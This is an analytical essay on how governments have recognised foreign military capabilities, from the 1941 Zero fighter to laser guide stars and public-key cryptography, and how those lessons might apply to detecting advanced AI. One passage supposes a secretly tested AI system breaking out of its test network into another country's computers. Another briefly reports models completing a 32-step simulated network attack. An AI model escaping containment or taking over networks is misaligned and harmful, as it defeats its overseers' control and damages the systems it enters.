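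The first report on the Zero was misleading. In November 1940 the naval attaché passed on a claim from a "reliable" source that the new fighter had two engines, one pulling from the front and one pushing from behind. He thought it was based on a Dutch design. Two months later the Japanese mistakenly allowed his assistant for air matters to sit in a real Zero at an exhibition at Haneda Airport. The assistant noted the aircraft's weight, engine power, landing gear and wing alloy. Some readers in Washington accused him of underestimating the weight and overestimating the speed.

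More evidence came from China, where the Chinese shot down a Zero over Chengdu in the spring of 1941. Warbird Forum's *Sussing out the 'Chengdu Zero'* describes how they used the wreckage and prisoners' testimony to produce a very accurate data sheet and set of drawings. The American naval attaché in Chongqing sent these to the Navy Department. Claire Chennault, an American airman organising a volunteer fighter group to help China, gave a copy to the War Department, which ignored it. He used the drawings to train his own pilots in Burma. Chennault already had a low opinion of the department's files. The CIA's *Claire Lee Chennault* recounts that he had once toured Japan's industrial districts with a camera, and later boasted that his notebooks held more about Japanese targets than the department did.

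Prisoners could also mislead. One captured bomber pilot told the Chinese that the Zero was meant to dive on an enemy, climb away and dive again, not perform extended aerobatics in combat. The Americans mistook his account of how the Japanese navy taught its pilots to fight for a description of the aircraft's limits, and in July 1941 an American major wrote that the Zero had a large turning circle. At low speed, it could turn more tightly than almost anything the Americans flew.

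The readers who wrongly rejected the Haneda report had some reason to doubt it. American engineers would not have built so light a fighter, because it meant leaving out the armour behind the pilot and self-sealing fuel tanks, and they could not see why anyone else would. Japan accepted the risk because its industry struggled to make powerful engines, and with a small engine only a very light aircraft could have the range and agility the navy wanted. Assuming that a rival will make the same choices as oneself is called mirror-imaging, and here it led readers to take a correct figure for a mistake.

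A strong prior belief can outweigh a good report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 2% chance that Japan has designed a world-class fighter, and that the attaché's report is ten times as likely if Japan has done so as if it has not. The report raises her odds from 1:49 to 10:49, or a 17% chance, and she may well decide that the attaché misread a dial. A colleague who began at 50% would finish at 91% on the same report. The first analyst updated correctly, but she was wrong to start from a belief formed in the 1920s without asking whether the reasons for it still held.

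Historians disagree about how far racism explains that belief. John Dower and David Kahn, writing in the 1980s, treated it as the main cause. When Pyke (2017) published an article on the same archives, a reader, James Pugh, asked whether racial assumptions might have influenced officers who never wrote them down. Pyke agreed that prejudice had played a part, but asked why a report from 1924 should be more accurate than one from 1940, since American officers were presumably no less racist in 1924. Among many hundreds of reports, he had found only about a dozen containing anything he could interpret as racism, and he gives more weight to Japanese secrecy. Pugh and Pyke both seem partly right. Secrecy explains why the Americans had so little evidence, but not why they kept guessing in the same direction, which the stereotype of the Japanese as imitators probably explains.

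The Americans recovered a Japanese Zero fighter in the summer of 1942. Its pilot had tried to make an emergency landing on Akutan, in the Aleutian Islands, and died when the wheels caught in a bog and the aircraft flipped over. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies* reports that an American crew reached the wreck on 12 July, and that the navy shipped it to San Diego, repaired it and flew it. Tactical and Technical Trends' *Mitsubishi-Nagoya Zero Fighter*, a wartime American bulletin, listed no armour on a Zero that had been examined and described its wing tanks as "believed not to be leakproof". Taking apart captured equipment to learn how it works is called materiel exploitation, and engineers now do it with AI-equipped drones recovered in Ukraine.

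By then, American pilots had been fighting Zeros for seven months. Pyke reports that Frederick Trapnell, who was in charge of the tests, said they gave the same general impression as earlier interviews with pilots. Combat had shown the Americans that the Zero was dangerous and taught them something about how to fight it, and the captured aircraft let them check and measure what they had learned.

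The captured Zero may have taught the Americans less than people often say. *Beyond Decision Superiority* (Borja, 2025), an article on intelligence and weapons procurement by a US naval intelligence officer, credits the captured plane with informing changes to the Hellcat, the American fighter that later outfought the Zero. But the US navy signed the contract for the first Hellcat in June 1941 and chose its more powerful engine on 26 April 1942, according to *The Akutan Zero* (2025), a blog post. The post is not a strong source, but if its dates are right, the navy made the main decisions before it had the captured Zero. Data from testing the Zero could still have influenced smaller changes and pilots' tactics.

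The failure also did less harm to the United States than the shock of 1941 suggests. American observers misjudged Japan's aircraft but assessed its industry accurately. They reported that Japan lacked skilled workers, machine tools and reserves of pilots, and could not win a long war in the air. Japanese designers kept producing excellent fighters, but the factories could not make enough of them, and oxen hauled some finished aircraft over dirt roads to the airfield. Pyke thinks that judging Japan's industry correctly mattered more than misjudging the Zero. That was true in a war that lasted nearly four years, but the opening surprise might have mattered much more in a short one.

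### The Soviet bomb of 1949

On 3 September 1949 an American weather aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. More flights collected more dust, and chemists identified it as fresh debris from a nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August. A panel of scientists reviewed the evidence and agreed with the chemists, and President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

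The CIA had not expected the Soviet Union to test an atomic bomb as early as August 1949. That July, American analysts had put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. They based these dates partly on how much uranium they thought the Soviet Union could get, and they did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American bomb project. A CIA memorandum repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the test, while another part of the government was examining fallout from the explosion.

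The US government nonetheless recognised the Soviet bomb within a month of the test, although the Soviets had not used it in war. In January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb. The case refutes the claim that recognition never comes before use, but it is a fairly easy one by Mahnken's standards. The Americans had invented the weapon, and their own use of it in 1945 had removed any doubt about what it could do. They only had to learn that a second country had it. Even so, Truman said in January 1953, a few days after leaving office, that he was not convinced the Soviets had a working bomb.

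The dust was good evidence for three reasons. Almost nothing except a bomb could have produced it, so its likelihood ratio was very high. The wind carried it abroad, which Moscow could not prevent. The Americans were also ready to detect it, because their air force had been organising a system to detect foreign tests since 1947 and its chemists knew from American bombs what to look for.

AI has no obvious equivalent. The closest thing to evidence with a very high likelihood ratio would be a result that is hard to produce and easy to check. A laboratory might publish a proof of a famous conjecture, or a long list of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Outsiders could verify either one without seeing the model, but they would still have to ask how much of the work people had done, and a laboratory can choose not to publish. Foreign testers could also run the model on new problems,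 but that too would need the owner's consent.

An accident would provide evidence more like the radioactive dust from a nuclear test. Suppose that a system being tested in secret broke out of its test network and got into computers in another country. The owners of those computers would have logs of what it did, whether or not its developer wanted them to. They might not know whose system it was, or even that it was an AI system, since a team of human hackers could have left similar traces. A government that wanted to be ready would have to study its own systems to work out beforehand what such traces look like, as the US Air Force did for nuclear tests after 1947.

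Even a perfect AI test might settle less than the radioactive dust did in 1949. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and the consequences of an explosion were well known by then, whereas AI systems improve by degrees and become good at some things before others. A model that can prove a theorem may be no use for breaking into a power grid, and officials would have to decide what level of ability should worry them.

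### Successes that attracted less attention

Governments have also recognised foreign weapons without a war or a single decisive test. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet scientist, secretly photographed technical documents on Soviet radars for the CIA. According to Borja, the Pentagon used the documents to develop jammers and missiles that home in on radar signals, which later helped American aircraft overcome Soviet-built air defences in Libya, Iraq and Serbia. Unlike the Haneda visit, Tolkachev's documents led to countermeasures, perhaps because their readers already took Soviet radars seriously.

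The case of China's anti-ship ballistic missile is based mainly on open sources. Nobody had previously fielded a ballistic missile that could hit a moving ship, so analysts had no established weapon or combat record to guide them. Mahnken (2011), in *China's Anti-Access Strategy in Historical and Theoretical Perspective*, divides an innovation into three stages, each with its own signs. In the speculation stage, a military sets up groups to explore an idea and studies what foreigners are doing. In the experimentation stage, it runs tests. In the implementation stage, it creates units, rewrites doctrine, opens new career paths, changes what officers study and holds field exercises.

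There were signs of China's anti-ship ballistic missile at every stage of its development. In 1972 a Chinese vice premier said that good missiles on shore made a big navy unnecessary. Chinese writers later published more than 50 commentaries on the Pershing II, an American missile whose warhead could manoeuvre. In 1996, after two American carrier groups appeared near Taiwan, a senior Chinese officer told the American army attaché that China would sink the carriers with ballistic missiles. A 2004 Chinese military handbook described five ways of using such missiles against carriers. By November 2009 the US Navy's senior intelligence officer for China was saying that the missile was close to operational.

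This was well before anyone had fired such a missile in a war. The programme still seems to have moved faster than the Americans expected, and Mahnken warns of a "strong tendency to underestimate the military capabilities of rising powers". A handbook is also better evidence of what an army wants to do than of whether its missiles can hit a ship. But the signs of implementation could be very useful for recognising military AI. Outsiders can't see software in a photograph, but they might notice a new unit to operate it, a course for that unit's officers and an exercise the unit takes part in.

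Successes of this kind rarely become famous, so collections of intelligence failures overstate how often governments fail, by an unknown amount. The known failures are also hard to blame on one group. *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism* quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who argued in 1978 that the crucial mistakes most often come from "the decision makers who consume the products of the intelligence services". The case of the Zero fits his argument only partly, because engineers and analysts rejected the good reports before senior decision-makers had much chance to.

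### Iraq and the weapons that did not exist

In 2002 the American and British governments believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to revive its nuclear programme. They invaded in March 2003, partly for that reason. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found no stockpiles and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991.

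In July 2004, Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, published an official review of British intelligence on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. He found no deliberate distortion. The main judgements relied on few human sources, and after the war the Secret Intelligence Service came to doubt several of those sources. The government's public dossier of September 2002 had made the intelligence seem stronger than it was, because it left out many of the analysts' warnings that the intelligence was thin.

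Butler also thought that analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western agencies had believed. Analysts did not want to underestimate Iraq again, and over the following decade cautious worst-case estimates gradually became the accepted view. The same could happen with AI, because analysts who were embarrassed by DeepSeek in January 2025 have some reason to overrate the next Chinese laboratory that claims a breakthrough.

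Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians in the 1980s. This made the later claims easier to believe, but past use did not show what Iraq had kept since. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons, which is an extreme case of a state's incentive to control what its rivals see.

Some of the evidence only seemed independent. American claims about mobile biological laboratories rested largely on the invented account of one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. Other evidence was sound but made little difference. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found almost nothing at the sites they visited. Butler was surprised that neither ministers nor the agencies re-examined the intelligence as these results came in. Officials who assume that a rival is hiding everything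 will take a failed search as more proof of how well he hides it. Ministers and the agencies should have decided before the inspectors left for Baghdad what result would change their minds.

The American and British governments invaded Iraq in 2003 without waiting for Saddam Hussein to use the weapons they believed he had. Invasion was the most drastic response available, and their evidence would at best have justified a less drastic one.

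### The PL-15 over Kashmir

On 7 May 2025 Indian and Pakistani aircraft fought one of the largest air battles in decades, mostly from their own sides of the border. Pakistan flew Chinese-made J-10C fighters armed with the PL-15, a Chinese long-range air-to-air missile not known to have been used in combat before. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, including French-made Rafales. India later admitted losses but did not say how many.

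That August, Reuters reported that Indian intelligence had misjudged the missile's range. Two Indian and three Pakistani officials told it that the Rafale pilots thought they were safe because they believed the PL-15 could reach only about 150 kilometres, the range usually given for the export version. Pakistani officials said the missile that hit a Rafale was fired from about 200 kilometres away, and the Indian officials said it was fired from even farther.

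If this is right, India had detected the missile and knew who made it and who had bought it, but misjudged its range. Sellers can publish one figure for customers and keep a better version at home, and the lower figure then becomes accepted as people repeat it. AI companies may similarly release one model and keep a stronger one for themselves. However, the report depends on unnamed officials, all of whom had an interest in the story. Pakistani officials also credited a network that fed their pilots data from other aircraft and ground radars, so range may not have been the whole explanation.

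The US Air Force had been worried about the PL-15, a Chinese air-to-air missile, for a decade. General Herbert Carlisle, the head of its Air Combat Command, said publicly in 2015 that American fighters needed a missile that could outrange it, and in 2019 the air force disclosed that it was developing one, the AIM-260. The US government had recognised the threat years before the PL-15 was used in combat, but hardly anyone outside the defence press noticed.

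## Secret capabilities that became public when others reproduced them

A government can sometimes get a hint of a rival's secret capability when people with no access to the project reach the same result independently and publish it. Unlike radioactive dust, wreckage or stolen documents, this evidence comes from outside the rival's programme. British and American secrets were reproduced this way at least three times between 1976 and 1990. The published accounts come from the academics who repeated the work and the people who had kept it secret, so they contain little about what Moscow knew.

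### Laser guide stars

Stars twinkle because the air bends their light by constantly changing amounts, which also blurs the view through a telescope on the ground. Adaptive optics corrects the blur with a thin mirror that changes shape. A sensor measures how the air has distorted the light of a bright star, a computer works out the opposite distortion, and small pistons push and pull the mirror into that shape. This all has to happen within a few thousandths of a second, before the air changes again. The astronomer Horace Babcock proposed the idea in 1953, according to *Making Stars to See Stars* (1992), a news report in the American Institute of Physics' magazine *Physics Today*.

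The star has to be bright and lie in almost the same direction as the object under study. For visible light, less than 1% of the sky is close enough to a suitable star for a full correction. When the American military photographed satellites from a mountain in Hawaii, it could use sunlight reflected off the satellite instead of a star. This did not work for faint satellites, or for aiming a laser at any satellite. A satellite 500 kilometres up moves about 25 metres in the time light takes to travel down from it and back, so the laser has to point ahead of it, through air that the satellite's light has not crossed. Humphreys, Bradley and Herrmann explain in *Sodium-layer Synthetic Beacons for Adaptive Optics* that the solution is to put an artificial star where the laser is aimed.

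In 1981 Julius Feinleib, of a small Massachusetts company called Adaptive Optics Associates, suggested in a classified proposal that a laser could make such a star. Air molecules scatter a little of any laser beam back towards the ground, so a laser focused a few kilometres up produces a bright spot there. Robert Fugate, the physicist who led the Air Force's experiments, later described how the idea began in *Interview of Robert Fugate* (McCray, 2000). One night on the mountain in Hawaii, Feinleib had noticed a laser that the staff were using to measure how clear the air was. When he presented his idea, the theorist David Fried told the meeting that it would not work, because the spot would be too low to sample enough of the atmosphere. Fried then did the calculations and changed his mind about a month later.

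The height of the spot was still a problem, especially for large telescopes. In the summer of 1982 Will Happer, a physicist in the JASON group of Pentagon advisers, suggested in another classified report that a laser could create an artificial star in a thin layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometres up. The atoms, probably left by meteors, glow when a laser of exactly the right yellow hits them. An artificial star at that height is above nearly all the turbulence, and its light reaches the telescope by almost the same path as a real star's.

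Fugate's team tested Feinleib's version in New Mexico in 1983. They pointed a laser almost exactly at Polaris and found that the returning laser light was distorted in nearly the same way as the starlight. In December 1984 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made a similar comparison with the sodium layer at White Sands, also in New Mexico. Both experiments measured the distortion but couldn't correct it, because neither used a flexible mirror. Lincoln Laboratory first sharpened an image with an artificial star in August 1988, and Fugate's team first corrected the distortion continuously in February 1989.

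In 1985, two French astronomers, Renaud Foy and Antoine Labeyrie, independently published the same idea in an open journal. Laird Thompson and Chet Gardner of the University of Illinois tried it, and in January 1987 they produced an artificial star in the sodium layer above Mauna Kea, Hawaii, but their laser was not focused well enough to measure the turbulence. Thompson then lost his funding for two years. He was still working towards his first measurements when the military published its own.

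Fugate announced the results at a meeting of the American Astronomical Society in Seattle on 27 May 1991. In *Revolutionary Imaging*, the Air Force historian Duffner writes that the audience of nearly 400 fell silent, then all began talking at once. Fugate remembered that Thompson, the next speaker, told them how thoroughly he had been beaten. In *Adaptive Optics in Astronomy*, Thompson notes that the Air Force telescope in New Mexico was nearly identical to designs that astronomers had put on paper, and estimates that the release brought astronomers' own systems forward by five to ten years.

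The civilian duplication was one cause of the release. Military researchers could read the astronomers' papers, and they saw that taxpayers were about to pay for the same work twice. Fugate said that the push for declassification began with the French paper and the formal process in 1988. The American Institute of Physics reported in 1992 that the process took about a year, but it may have counted only the last stage. The end of the Cold War was the other cause, and Fugate doubted that the release would have been possible without it. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, had also cancelled its ground-based laser, which helped.

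The end of the Cold War was probably the more important cause, since the idea had been in print for six years by 1991 and that alone had not persuaded the Pentagon to release anything. But duplication helps to explain why the Pentagon released this project while keeping many others secret.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked on the theory of adaptive optics in the 1970s, remembered a more personal cause. In Web of Stories' *Claire Max and adaptive optics*, recorded in 1998, he credits Claire Max of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with persuading the Air Force that it needed outsiders' help. In a companion recording, *Adaptive optics and the problems of classification*, he argues that secrecy stopped progress both inside and outside the military. He seems right about many astronomers, who saw little point in competing with military budgets, but wrong about the military researchers,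 who had a working system by 1989. Dyson also called the laser guide star Max's invention, which shows how easily people lose track of who had an idea first when the early documents are secret.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armies spent much effort distributing keys, and an enemy who captured one could read everything sent with it. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, wondered whether a shared key was necessary. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces his idea to an unnamed engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who proposed during the Second World War that the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver could subtract it because he knew what he had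 added.

In January 1970 Ellis set out in an internal report how a digital version might be possible. It needed what is now called a trapdoor function, a calculation that anyone can do but only someone with a special piece of information can easily undo. *Non-secret encryption*, a textbook account, notes that Ellis could not find a suitable one. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. He said it took him a single evening.

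Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, dated 20 November, uses prime numbers. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but working out which two primes somebody has multiplied is very hard. The receiver picks two primes, P and Q, keeps them secret and sends out their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number C, raises it to the power N, divides by N and transmits the remainder, D:

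D = C^N mod N

"Mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Suppose P is 3 and Q is 5, so N is 15, and the message is the number 2. Multiplying fifteen 2s together gives 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, so the sender transmits 8.

The receiver recovers the message by working with each prime separately. For the prime 5, he needs a power that, when multiplied by the other prime, 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4, which is one less than 5. The power 3 works, because 3 × 3 = 9. He cubes 8 to get 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. For the prime 3, the same rule gives a power of 1, and 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, which was the message. An eavesdropper who has seen 15 and 8 cannot follow these steps without the primes. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and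 5, but no publicly known method can factor a well-chosen number of several hundred digits on today's computers.

In January 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described a different method, which lets two people agree on a secret number even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. GCHQ published none of this. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a method essentially the same as Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found a slightly more general version of Cocks's method, now known as RSA. That July an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, wrote to a professional engineering society, warning that publishing such work might break export law. He said he was writing as a private citizen.

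GCHQ remained silent for another 20 years. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis explains that most scientists want to publish first, but cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know least about it. Diffie heard rumours of the British work and visited Ellis in 1982. Ellis would say very little, but he told Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did", according to *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019).

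GCHQ released Ellis's history in December 1997, as part of what it described as a wider government move towards openness. Schneier dates the release to 1 December. Ellis had died on 25 November. *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Blaze, 1997), an email from a well-known cryptographer to a mailing list, pointed readers to the history on 16 December, and Cocks gave a public lecture on the work on 18 December. The history was the first of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim.

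### Differential cryptanalysis

Adi Shamir helped expose another secret. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect its unclassified data. IBM had designed it with advice from the NSA. The cipher's workings were public, but IBM did not explain why it had chosen the numbers in the eight tables, called S-boxes, that scramble the message. Some academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in these tables.

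Differential cryptanalysis is a way of attacking such ciphers by comparing pairs of messages. Suppose two messages, 1011 and 1001, differ only in the third digit, and the cipher mixes in a secret key, 0110, by flipping each digit where the key has a 1. The results are 1101 and 1111, which again differ only in the third digit. The attacker doesn't know the key, but he knows this step leaves the difference unchanged. The S-boxes do change it, but unevenly, so some differences come out more often than others. An attacker who can get enough chosen pairs encrypted can use this unevenness to work back to the key.

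Shamir and Eli Biham, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, presented the method in 1990 and used it to break simplified versions of DES. In 1992 they published an attack on the full cipher that needed 2^47 chosen messages, or about 140 trillion. This was faster in theory than trying every key, but no real attacker was likely to obtain that many messages. They also found that DES resisted their method strangely well. Even slight changes to the S-boxes usually made the cipher much easier to break.

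Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team knew of the method in 1974 and chose the S-boxes to withstand it. One of their rules was that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight could produce the same output difference. After discussions with the NSA, IBM decided not to publish these rules because anyone who read them could have worked out the attack. It was effective against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost some of its lead in cryptography if others had learned of it.

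Designers in other countries therefore kept building ciphers without knowing about the attack. The Japanese telephone company NTT published one called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir's method broke it easily.

### How long each secret lasted

For each idea, the table gives the time from the first secret description to the first open one, and from the first open description to the first official account of the secret work. For differential cryptanalysis, the NSA left that account to Coppersmith at IBM.

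| Capability | Secret discovery | Open reproduction | Disclosure | Discovery to reproduction | Reproduction to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser guide stars | 1981 | 1985 | 1991 | 4 years | 6 years |
| Public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 | 6 years | 21 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 | 16 years | 4 years |

The first interval could reasonably start from Cocks's working method instead of Ellis's idea, which would make the British lead over RSA about three and a half years. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, rounds this to four. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* dates the work of all three British inventors to 1973, although it was spread over four years. When the laser guide star was announced, people outside the military had reproduced the idea and part of the equipment, but not a working system. The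 table therefore understates how long a government could expect a lead in usable equipment to last.

### Reproduction and priority

Any government that read Foy and Labeyrie's 1985 paper could learn that an artificial star was possible, but not that the US Air Force had already tested one. Only disclosure could show that the Air Force had been first. After its work was released, *Laser guide star adaptive optics present and future*, a review from Livermore, could list Happer's 1982 proposal beside the French one and call them independent.

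A government that claims priority so late has an interest in being believed, so outsiders need more than its word. GCHQ had dated papers. IBM had better evidence, because the S-boxes had been public since the mid-1970s, and a designer who did not know of the attack would have been very unlikely to choose S-boxes that resisted it so well. Outsiders could not recognise this evidence until Biham and Shamir had rediscovered the attack. Researchers who reproduce a secret technique can therefore sometimes recognise traces of it in a rival's older products.

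Even without such traces, a public reproduction is evidence that a rival has the capability, because it suggests that the problem was easier than it looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts think a certain code-breaking technique is equally likely to be easy or hard to find. They give a rival agency an 80% chance of having it if it is easy and 10% if it is hard, or 45% overall. Then a small university group publishes the technique. The analysts judge that such a group had a 60% chance of succeeding if the problem was easy and 10% if it was hard. The chance that it was easy therefore rises from 50% to about 86%, and the chance that the rival has the technique rises to 70%. But the analysts would now give the same 70% estimate for any other agency of similar skill, since they have learned nothing specific to this one.

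A government that guesses a rival has a secret capability would also know little about whether the rival uses it. An analyst in Moscow who guessed in 1977 that Western agencies had discovered public-key cryptography first would have been right about GCHQ, but probably wrong to assume that Western armed forces relied on it. As Schneier (1998) pointed out in *Crypto-Gram*, the first known military device to use it was the STU-III, an American secure telephone that was not built until the mid-1980s.

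### The secrets missing from the table

The table includes only secrets that eventually became public. If an agency made a discovery in 1974 and has kept it secret ever since, its interval of more than 50 years can't be included in an average. The known cases therefore probably understate how long secrets last, by an unknown amount.

Even after a technique becomes public, outsiders may not know who else had it in secret or how much secret work was done. The NSA has sometimes claimed that it had public-key cryptography before it learned of it from the British or the press, but Schneier noted in 1998 that outsiders still didn't know whether this was true. The 1992 news report described two military experiments with laser guide stars. A reader, David Sandler, then wrote in to say that his own group had carried out a third in San Diego in 1989 and 1990. Without his letter, which appears in the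 American Institute of Physics' *Adaptive Optics*, a page of readers' letters, outsiders might have taken the two experiments for the whole programme.

Governments also publish secrets that nobody else has reproduced. In the 1960s, American satellites built to detect Soviet nuclear tests recorded dozens of bursts of gamma rays. By 1967 it was clear that the bursts came from all over the sky and had nothing to do with secret Soviet tests. The American Institute of Physics says the military did not allow publication until 1973. Astronomers learned of an important natural phenomenon at least six years late, and the public missed a useful example of analysts ruling out a possible false alarm without outside help.

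### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's recipe

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that, with one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training makes successful approaches more likely. It published graphs showing that o1's scores rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. But it did not publish the details of its training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly so that competitors could not learn from the full version.

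DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later, with a paper describing how the model was trained. For each problem, the model being trained wrote a group of answers. A program checked mathematical answers against known solutions and ran computer code through tests. The training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above their group's average and less likely to produce those that scored below it. DeepSeek first tried this on an ordinary language model without any worked examples of reasoning, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added some worked examples and further rounds of training. It reported that R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for the finished version of o1.

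Within days, researchers at Berkeley used a similar method to teach a very small model to solve a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. The puzzle is much easier than the AIME, but the result showed that the basic procedure worked for other researchers, which a benchmark score could not have shown.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, soon acknowledged the result, writing on 28 January that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Both claims could be true, since a company can work out a training method by itself and still take some of its data from a competitor. But if DeepSeek did train on that output, R1 was a less independent reproduction than the historical ones.

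OpenAI had announced the capability and kept only the method secret, whereas in the older cases, from the 1970s and 1980s, the public did not know there was anything to reproduce. Everyone who followed the field knew by the end of September 2024 that a model could reason this well, and DeepSeek could check its progress against o1's published scores. People who know that a problem has a solution are more willing to spend time and money on it, and they waste less of both on approaches that cannot work. Something similar happened inside GCHQ, where Ellis had shown that his scheme was possible in principle before Cocks looked for a way to do it.

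Rival governments also learned different things from the two publications. Diffie and Hellman's paper was weak evidence that GCHQ secretly had the capability it described. When DeepSeek published R1, which startled Washington, OpenAI was already known to have such a model. R1 showed that a Chinese company had one too, and anyone could check because DeepSeek released the parameters. Beijing could learn from DeepSeek how OpenAI's o1 probably worked, although OpenAI may have used a different method.

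The four months also understate the time between discovery and reproduction, because they run from OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI must have had the method for some time before that. Reuters reported in November 2023 that a secret OpenAI project called Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems. If that project led to o1, as many people have assumed, more than a year passed between the secret discovery and its reproduction.

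### The 32-step network attack

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks. In one, which represents a company's network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take control, so a model that can find a single flaw but cannot plan ahead will get stuck. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in May.

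OpenAI could hardly have trained a new model in response to Anthropic's result in so short a time, so the two companies almost certainly reached the same level by working in parallel. A government that had seen only the first result would have been wise to assume that others were close behind. But the short interval is weak evidence of how soon a Chinese laboratory or an army could do the same, because OpenAI and Anthropic have similar resources and may have made similar choices.

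As with o1, the companies kept their training methods secret, but the capability was public. The institute had tested both models on the same range, so outsiders did not have to rely on each company's own account. However, the order of the results shows only which model passed the test first. Another developer might have had an equally capable model earlier and told nobody. An army with such a model would be in much the same position as GCHQ in 1973. Its rivals could learn from others' results that such a model was possible without learning that the army had one.

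## What can be seen of data centres, chips and electricity

An army that kept its best model secret would still need chips, electricity, a building and engineers to run it. Most researchers who study how to detect these from abroad want to know how one state could catch another breaking a treaty to limit AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which need little or no help from the suspected state: satellites and other remote sensing, electricity monitoring, customs records, financial records and informants. A government could also use these five against a rival with which it has no treaty.

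### Buildings and heat

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, maps large data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. It looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Images taken months apart show when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and finish each stage. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* applies this method to a site in northern China. Epoch estimates that the site has 221 megawatts of power and computing capacity equal to 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One building had all its chillers, the machines that carry away the chips' heat, and lacked only a roof, so Epoch expected it to open by the end of 2026.

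China has been building data centres openly and on a huge scale, so an analyst in Washington could learn about them without a spy, but she would not learn what each site is for. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national project, launched in February 2022, to process data from the crowded east in western regions with cooler weather and plentiful renewable power. The project has eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. By 2023 China had 633 large or very large data centres. The network already runs a system that checks the hygiene of noodle stalls in Changsha, and Hanso thinks the army could use the same computing for joint operations.

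Observers often cannot tell who uses a data centre, even when they know who owns it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that, after a perfect analysis of a site, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". Epoch was describing American data centres, whose owners file permits and talk to the press.

A warm roof in an infrared image is poor evidence of what is under it, unless the analyst can compare it with similar roofs nearby. Wasil and colleagues thought infrared images particularly promising, because chips give off a lot of heat and their owners would struggle to mask it. But a thermal satellite measures the temperature of whatever surface it can see, usually a roof. The blogger Andy Masley, criticising a paper on whether data centres warm the land around them, argued that the centres look hot from space because they are buildings.

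### How small a data centre can be and still be found

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates the smallest data centre that each method can detect, allowing about one kilowatt of electricity for each H100-equivalent. The table gives the estimates for a data centre that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
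|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, unusual on so small a building | Fairly good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on something the size of a shipping container | Very poor |

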